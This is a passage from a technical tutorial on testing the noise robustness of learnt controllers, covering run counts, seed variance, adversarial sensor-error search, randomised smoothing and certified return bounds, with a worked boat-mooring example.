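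### Comparing two controllers

Showing that one controller is better than another takes far more runs than most people would guess. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 runs per controller, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Abuelsamen calculates that 20 runs per controller are too few to statistically distinguish even a difference of 20 percentage points.

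A comparison of two controllers is more precise if both start from the same states and face the same disturbances, because a hard starting state then lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels in the difference. Abuelsamen estimates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference if the two controllers have different outcomes in 30% of the pairs. Matching is easy in a simulator, and it can also be used to compare a single controller with and without noise.

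Graded scores also make a difference easier to detect. A pass/fail result is the same for a boat that drifts to 5.9σw as for one that never moves. In the earlier week-long test of the boat, the failure count would probably have been zero with and without noise, while the average cost would have clearly shown the change from 1 to 2. Abuelsamen cites a comparison by Snyder and colleagues in which establishing a gap took 80 runs with pass/fail results and 18 with a continuous score.

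Testers also like to watch the results come in and stop once the difference looks convincing. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the rate of false alarms, because chance has many opportunities to produce a convincing difference. Snyder and colleagues designed a test that remains valid however often the tester looks. It starts with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of runs, with scores r₁ for the new controller and r₀ for the old one, both between 0 and 1, the tester multiplies the evidence by

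1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

The weight ξ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend only on earlier runs. If the new controller is no better on average, the expected value of each factor is at most 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so a tester who stops at 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With ξ = 0.5, the evidence passes 20 after eight pairs if the new controller always succeeds and the old one always fails. On data from more than 6,500 real and simulated runs, the method needed up to 70% fewer runs than standard tests with a fixed number of runs.

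### One network or a training method

Researchers often want to know whether a training method produces robust controllers, not just whether one network is robust. Training the same way with another random seed gives a different network, and no amount of testing on the first network shows how different. Suppose researchers train n_s networks and test each one n_r times. A simplified version of a formula in Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives the variance of the overall average as

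σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_run/(n_s n_r)

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the true scores of different networks, and σ_run is the standard deviation of the scores of single runs with one network. If a method's networks succeed in about half of their runs, σ_run is about 50 percentage points. If σ_seed is 10 points, testing one network 500 times gives an average with a standard error of 10.2 points. Testing ten networks 50 times each takes the same number of test runs and lowers the standard error to 3.9 points, but it requires training nine more networks.

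The *CORE-RL* results leave open whether safety constraints make controllers more sensitive to noise. The two constrained networks had the fewest failures without noise and the most with noisy readings. On the car task, too, constrained PPO did better than ordinary PPO when there was no noise, but with 5% noise on the readings it did worse, failing in 85.7% of runs compared with 74.5%. With 10,000 runs each, the failure rates are accurate to about one percentage point for these particular networks. But GS and colleagues trained only one network per algorithm on each task, all with seed 0, which is too few to support a conclusion about the training methods.

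Detecting a difference of Δ between two methods at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power requires about 16σ²_seed/Δ² networks per method, each trained from a different seed, where σ_seed is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works this out for reinforcement learning as a final stage of training and finds that detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points requires about a hundred seeds, which implies a σ_seed of about 5 points. The paper warns against substituting the fluctuation within one training run, which is a different quantity.

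Reveron-Fonseca trained agents with and without memory to find a red ball on a small grid. About ten matched seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success rate. Detecting the same difference would have taken about a hundred seeds if each network had received only a yes/no verdict on whether it had learnt the task, because 76% of the variation in the verdicts came from chance in the evaluation. Labelling each network "robust" or "not robust" would probably discard information in the same way.

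Tests with noise may need more seeds than tests without it. When D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 copies of an image classifier, the spread in accuracy was more than twenty times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. By the formula above, detecting the same difference between two training methods would take almost 500 times as many copies on the pixelated photographs. The increase may be smaller for controllers, but a number of seeds that gives a stable average without noise may not give one with noise.

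Using very few seeds can make the spread look smaller than it is. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tests for safe reinforcement learning, compared results from 3 and 20 seeds. With 3 seeds, the ranking of the methods was unclear. On two tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three networks happened to perform similarly.

*SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and found that 38 did not discuss multiple training runs. It recommends at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Even well-designed robot tests often cover a single network, because training a large one is expensive. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, states that its uncertainty estimates describe individual trained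 networks and leave out the randomness of training.

### Robust pursuit of a bad reward

A controller may keep its return under noise and still do something its designer didn't want. With noise on its actions, the PPO car reached its goal in all 10,000 runs at each noise level up to 10%. It also broke the safety budget in about 20% of runs at every level, as it did without noise, because its training reward didn't include that budget. Noisy sensor readings did stop the car from reaching its goal, so it was robust only to action noise. But a controller that keeps its return under sensor noise could still behave in unwanted ways.

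The reward can also favour the wrong behaviour. Abuelsamen describes PhysHOI, a system that learns to imitate recordings of people handling objects. One of its rewards is highest if the simulated body never touches the object, because contact disturbs the recorded motion. A controller that kept this reward high under any amount of sensor noise would reliably avoid the object instead of handling it.

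If the engineer scores the noise test with the training reward, the test can't reveal a mistake in that reward. A boat mistakenly programmed to hold its position 50 metres from the real mooring would pass a noise test that measures the distance to the programmed target. Abuelsamen's remedy is to measure something the controller was not trained on, such as how deeply a simulated hand sinks into the object it holds. For the boat, the engineer could measure the distance to the real mooring.

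### What to report

Of the 89 papers in Abuelsamen's survey that tested a real robot, 19 don't report the number of runs. Among those that report a number per condition, ten is the most common. Abuelsamen suggests 40 runs for each type of disturbance if the aim is only to rank them. To claim that a particular disturbance lowers the success rate, he suggests 101 runs with it and 101 without. His suggested numbers come from calculations, and nobody has yet tried the full protocol on a robot hand.

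Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing down the exact success criterion before the test and having someone else score the runs. When they watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip over the cup while putting it down, two of them counted the run as a failure and a third counted it as a success. They also advise testers to alternate between controllers within a session without knowing which one is running. The TRI LBM Team did this in its real-robot tests, with 50 runs per task, controller and condition.

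For sensor noise, the report should also describe how the errors behave over time and whether the controller includes a filter. DFKI runs its noise test with and without a low-pass filter, which separates the controller's own tolerance from the filter's contribution. It also requires controllers to handle at least as much noise as real hardware has in its velocity readings.

A complete report on the boat could be quite short:

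| What to state | Entry for the boat |
|---|---|
| Controller | Gain of 1 on the latest reading, no filter or memory |
| Plant and starting state | Simulated boat, starting on target, 200 steps of one minute |
| Noise | Gaussian error on every position reading, mean zero, independent from minute to minute, σv = σw |
| Score and failure criterion | Mean squared distance from the real mooring; failure beyond 6σw |
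| Number of runs | 50 with noise and 50 without, with the same currents |
| Average result | Cost of 1 without noise and 2 with it |
| Failures | None in 50 runs with noise; 95% upper limit of 5.8% per run |
| Baseline | Gain of 0.618, with a cost of 1.62 under the same noise |
| A different noise | Constant bias of σw: cost of 2, compared with 2.17 for the baseline |
| Training | None, because the gain comes from a formula |

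For a learnt controller, the last entry would give the training noise, the number of networks and the result for each one. It should also say how the researchers chose the network they tested, because the one with the best noise-free score out of ten is not typical of the method. If they also publish the outcome of every run, readers whose rocks are at 4σw instead of 6σw can count the failures for themselves.

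## Worst-case search and guaranteed bounds

Random errors seldom point in the most harmful direction, and the more numbers a controller reads, the less often they do. Suppose a controller reads d numbers and its single action is a weighted sum of them:

u = k₁y₁ + k₂y₂ + … + k_d·y_d

Let the length of an error be the square root of the sum of its squared components. An error of length ε changes the action most when it is proportional to the weights. The change is then ε|k|, where |k| is the length of the list of weights. If the error's direction is random, on average only 1/d of its squared length lies in the direction of the weights, where d is the number of readings. Its root-mean-square effect is therefore ε|k|/√d. This is 10 times smaller than the worst effect for 100 readings, 100 times smaller for 10,000, and 84 times smaller for an 84 × 84 image.

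Running more tests with random sensor errors hardly helps find the worst case. With 100 readings, only about one random error in 20 million shifts the action in the harmful direction at least half as far as the worst error of the same length. If the loss grows with the square of the error in the action, random errors cause on average 1% of the loss that the worst one causes.

The ratio changes if the limit applies to each reading separately. In the worst case, every reading's error is then at its limit and has the same sign as that reading's weight. This moves the action about 17 times as far as errors drawn uniformly within the limits if all 100 weights have the same size, but only about 1.7 times as far if one reading has nearly all the weight.

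### Searching for harmful errors

A simple search starts from the true reading and calculates which small change would most lower a network's estimate of the value of the controller's action. It changes the reading slightly in that direction, brings it back within the limit if necessary, and repeats. But the error that does the most immediate damage may not lower the return most, because an error that looks harmless can steer the system to a state where later errors do far more harm.

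A good search therefore has to plan ahead. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that choosing the errors for a fixed controller without memory is an ordinary MDP. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turns this result into a practical test by using reinforcement learning to train a second network that chooses the errors.

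The first example is a small grid with a goal and several traps, where the optimal policy can be calculated exactly. An adversary that reports a neighbouring cell instead of the true one repeatedly makes this policy walk into a trap. A policy with memory, calculated for that adversary, earns an almost perfect reward, so nearly all of the first policy's loss is excess loss.

Trained networks were then tested on four simulated robots. SA-PPO is PPO with the 2020 paper's penalty on shifts in the action probabilities. The random errors are drawn uniformly within the same limits as the errors found by search. Each return is an average over 50 runs.

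| Robot | Limit on each reading's error | Training | No error | Random error | Learnt adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | PPO | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | PPO | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 2,908 |
| Ant | 0.15 | PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |
| Ant | 0.15 | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 2,511 |
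| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | PPO | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,028 |

The Ant controller trained with PPO lost 7% of its return under random errors. Under the learnt adversary, its return was negative because the robot moved backwards. On Ant and HalfCheetah, PPO would rank above SA-PPO in a test with random errors, but it ranks below SA-PPO under the learnt adversary.

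Four weaker search methods reduced the same PPO controller's average return on Ant to 4,934, 3,668, 1,759 and 268. A tester who had tried only the first method would have reported a loss of 13%. On Walker2d, that method left the SA-PPO controller with a higher return than it had without errors.

A search that finds harmful errors within the stated limit proves that the controller is weak, but if it finds none, the controller may be robust or the search may be poor. The worst possible return on Ant may be even lower than −872, because a learnt adversary is near-optimal at best.

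### Do real sensors fail like this?

A faulty sensor doesn't adjust its errors to the state of the system or to the controller's weaknesses. Errors found by search are therefore usually harsher than real ones of the same size, but real errors with a common cause can be just as harsh. Suppose a controller averages 100 pressure sensors that share a power supply. If a drop in voltage makes them all read slightly high, the average shifts as far as errors of that size can move it. Independent biases of the same size would typically shift it only a tenth as far. A common cause is unlikely to reproduce a worst-case error that raises some pixels of an image and lowers others in an irregular pattern.

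Unrestricted worst-case errors can also make a task impossible for any controller. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot on a narrow bridge. On open ground, the robot can lose nearly all its sensor information and still recover, but on the bridge the same loss makes crossing virtually impossible. If the bridge is the only route, we can learn little about the controller from a low return.

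Their remedy is to allow only perturbations that leave part of the return within reach. Let Q₀ be the best achievable value of an action without perturbations, and Q₁ the best achievable value under the worst ones. A perturbation is α-reward-preserving if a controller adapted to it could still achieve at least

Q₁ + α(Q₀ − Q₁)

With Q₀ = 100, Q₁ = 20 and α = 0.3, a return of at least 44 must remain achievable. This caps the unavoidable loss, and any loss beyond the cap is excess loss. Schott and colleagues designed the method for training, but it would suit testing too. However, the best adapted controller is rarely known, so in larger problems they rely on a network's estimate of the achievable return.

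The usual limit on pixel changes may be the wrong one for cameras. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that changes within this limit often produce images that the environment could never generate. They instead define realistic errors by their distance from images that the environment could generate. A slightly displaced camera, for example, produces a realistic image but changes many pixels by large amounts, so a controller that withstands every change of one brightness level may still fail when someone knocks the camera.

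Worst-case analysis covers every pattern of errors within the limit, including jitter, bias and drift, but it applies only if the real errors stay within that limit. Gaussian noise exceeds three standard deviations in 0.27% of readings, so a run of 1,000 steps with 100 readings per step would exceed a limit set at that level about 270 times.

### Bounding the network's outputs

A certificate replaces the search with a proof. One method calculates a range for each unit's value, starting with the range of possible readings. Suppose a reading lies between 0.9 and 1.1. One unit doubles it, a second copies it, and the output is the first unit minus twice the second, so it is always zero. But a calculation that handles each unit separately gives both the first unit and twice the second a range of 1.8 to 2.2, and concludes that the output lies between −0.4 and 0.4. This bound is valid but loose,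 and the looseness can build up from layer to layer. Better methods track how the units depend on the inputs.

CARRL, an early use of such bounds in reinforcement learning, chooses the action with the highest guaranteed Q. According to *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021), the guarantee essentially covers only the network's estimate of Q, not the reward the controller will earn.

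A more direct approach is to prove that no permitted error changes the action. If this holds at every step, the return can't change either. But a single unproven step invalidates the guarantee. If the proof succeeds at each step with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance that it succeeds at all 1,000 steps of a run is only 37%. The approach doesn't work for continuous actions, because almost any error changes the action slightly.

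Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, deal with the unproven steps by following every course that the run could take. They first average the network's Q over Gaussian noise in the reading, with standard deviation σ, which limits how fast Q can change. Rescale these averages so that the possible values run from 0 to 1, and let q₁ and q₂ be the values of the best and second-best actions. The best action stays the same for every error shorter than

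r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, r is 0.26σ. If the permitted error is larger than r, the method follows the second-best action as well, and others if necessary, each in its own branch. The lowest return over all branches is the certificate.

The search requires a simulator without randomness, because each action must lead to a single next state. It can also become very slow. Two possible actions at each of 20 vulnerable steps produce about a million branches, although the search can skip some of them. On the Atari game Freeway, Wu and colleagues obtained useful bounds for several controllers. On Pong, the bounds were above zero only for small errors.

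### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for the whole run without analysing the network. Kumar and colleagues add fresh Gaussian noise to every reading, both in training and in use. Let p be the probability that the controller achieves some result with this added noise alone, for example a return of at least 400. Now suppose that an adversary adds errors with a total length of at most B, where B² is the sum of the squared errors over all readings and all steps. The probability of the same result is then still at least

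Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

| Total length of the errors | Guaranteed probability if p = 99% | Guaranteed probability if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 96.6% | 78.3% |
| σ | 90.8% | 61.1% |
| 2σ | 62.8% | 23.6% |
| 3σ | 25.0% | 4.3% |

The guarantee works because the added noise masks the errors. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to readings of 1.0 and 1.1, the controller receives almost the same distribution of values in both cases, so its behaviour can't differ much on average. The theorem holds for any network and any system, even if the adversary chooses each error based on everything that has happened so far.

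The permitted errors are small compared with the noise that the controller already handles. A 200-step cart-and-pole run with four readings per step contains 800 numbers, so the added noise has a typical total length of √800 σ, or about 28σ. Adversarial errors with a total length of σ lower the guarantee from 99% to 90.8%. The factor of 28 is the same √d as before, because the theorem must hold for the worst direction in 800 dimensions.

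The guarantee weakens over longer runs because errors of length ε at each of H steps have a total length of ε√H. Wu and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound percentiles of the return. With ε = 0.1σ and 100 steps, the median return under the worst errors is at least the 16th percentile of the returns with the added noise alone. With 400 steps, the guarantee falls to about the 2nd percentile.

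For a single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, Kumar and colleagues guaranteed a higher average return than an ordinary controller kept when a search looked for the most damaging sensor errors with the same total size. The same was true for the cart-and-pole task. For a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 goals, the guarantee was useless. They explain that it has to cover systems in which one early error ruins everything that follows, whereas a mistake in one round of Pong has little effect on the next.

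At a gain of 1, smoothing makes the boat far less safe, and the guarantee it provides is unnecessary. With an exact sensor, the boat strays beyond 6σw in fewer than one in a million runs of 200 steps. Adding noise with σ = σw raises this failure rate to 0.44%. The theorem then guarantees that errors with a total length of σw can't raise it above 5.3%. The true worst case for the smoothed boat is about 0.46%, because each error affects only the next position. Without the added noise, the same errors would still cause failure in fewer than one run in a million.

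### Guarantees that penalise bad runs

A guaranteed average can hide a few disastrous runs. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a score that penalises them:

(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], with β below 0

For small β, this score is approximately the average return plus β/2 times the variance of the return. If a controller's return is 1 in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest, its average return is 0.9, but its score with β = −0.6 is 0.87.

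The method extends *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which bounds the average return of a smoothed controller by solving an optimisation problem. The optimisation covers every way sensor errors could shift the probabilities of different runs, rather than every sequence of errors. The new paper estimates the bound from sampled runs, with 99% confidence.

The new paper's derivation assumes that only the first reading is wrong, on the grounds that an early error influences the rest of the run. That reasoning doesn't justify a guarantee against later errors, but the theorem from Kumar and colleagues does. It implies that errors with a total length of B, spread over the run in any way, can change the probability of any result by at most 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1, the same limit that the new paper derives for the first reading.

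On a simulated lunar lander, a cart and pole, and a machine that needs timely repairs, training that penalised variable returns generally raised the certified scores, especially for large errors. Too strong a penalty lowered them again. The lander's scores rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8.

The lander's added noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, while the errors had a total size of up to 1. Errors of total size 0.2 could already change the probability of a result by up to 95 percentage points, so the bound depends mostly on the worst sampled runs. Risk-averse training improves those runs, which may explain much of the benefit. The sampling procedure printed in the paper applies the exponential after every step instead of once per run. If the code did the same, the certified scores are wrong.

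### Between a search and a certificate

A search and a certificate limit the true worst case from opposite sides, provided that they apply to the same controller and the same set of errors:

certified return ≤ true worst-case return ≤ lowest return found by search

Many published results don't meet that condition, because their limits differ.

| Method | Limit on the errors | Run and system | Result |
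|---|---|---|---|
| Learnt adversary (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.05 to 0.15 on each reading, at every step | Simulated runs | A return that permitted errors do cause |
| Branching search (Wu and colleagues) | A fixed length at each step | Finite run, simulator without randomness | Lower bound on the return from a given start |
| Smoothing (Kumar and colleagues) | A total length over the run | Finite run, same system as in the sampled runs | Lower bound on the average return, 95% confidence |
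| Risk-sensitive bound (Li, Panda and Xiang) | A total size of up to 1 in the lander test | Finite run, same system as in the sampled runs | Lower bound on the risk-averse score, 99% confidence |

In the Hopper test, each of 11 readings could be wrong by up to 0.075 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the Euclidean length of all these errors together can reach 7.9. To certify the controller against them at B = σ, the designer would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 7.9 to each reading, about 105 times the error that the test allowed. The certificates cover a real machine only if the simulator matches it or the sampled runs come from the machine itself.

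Wu and colleagues compared their branching certificate directly with a search. The two gave the same return for a wide range of error sizes, which establishes the worst case for those controllers in the simulator at those sizes. Kumar and colleagues found that their smoothed controllers did much better under search than the certificate guaranteed, but couldn't tell whether the certificate was loose or the search was weak. The noise added by smoothing makes searching harder, because the adversary has no advance access to the noise the controller will receive.

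For the boat, a few lines of algebra give both limits. Take a gain of k = 0.282 and sensor errors of at most 3σw. A constant error of 3σw gives a cost of 11.06, so the worst cost is at least that. For the certificate, note that the boat moves from x to (1 − k)x − kv before the current pushes it. Since squaring is a convex function,

((1 − k)x − kv)² ≤ (1 − k)x² + kv²

In units of σw, v² is at most 9 and the current adds 1 to the mean square, so E[x²] ≤ (1 − k)E[x²] + 9k + 1. The cost is therefore at most 9 + 1/k ≈ 12.55 for any pattern of errors that doesn't depend on the future current. Errors of 3σw with a random sign at each step would give a cost of only 3.54.

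The certificate is sufficient if the owner can accept a cost of 13, but the owner has to change the gain if the cost must stay below 11. If the limit is 12, determining whether the gain is acceptable still requires finding worse errors or proving a tighter bound.
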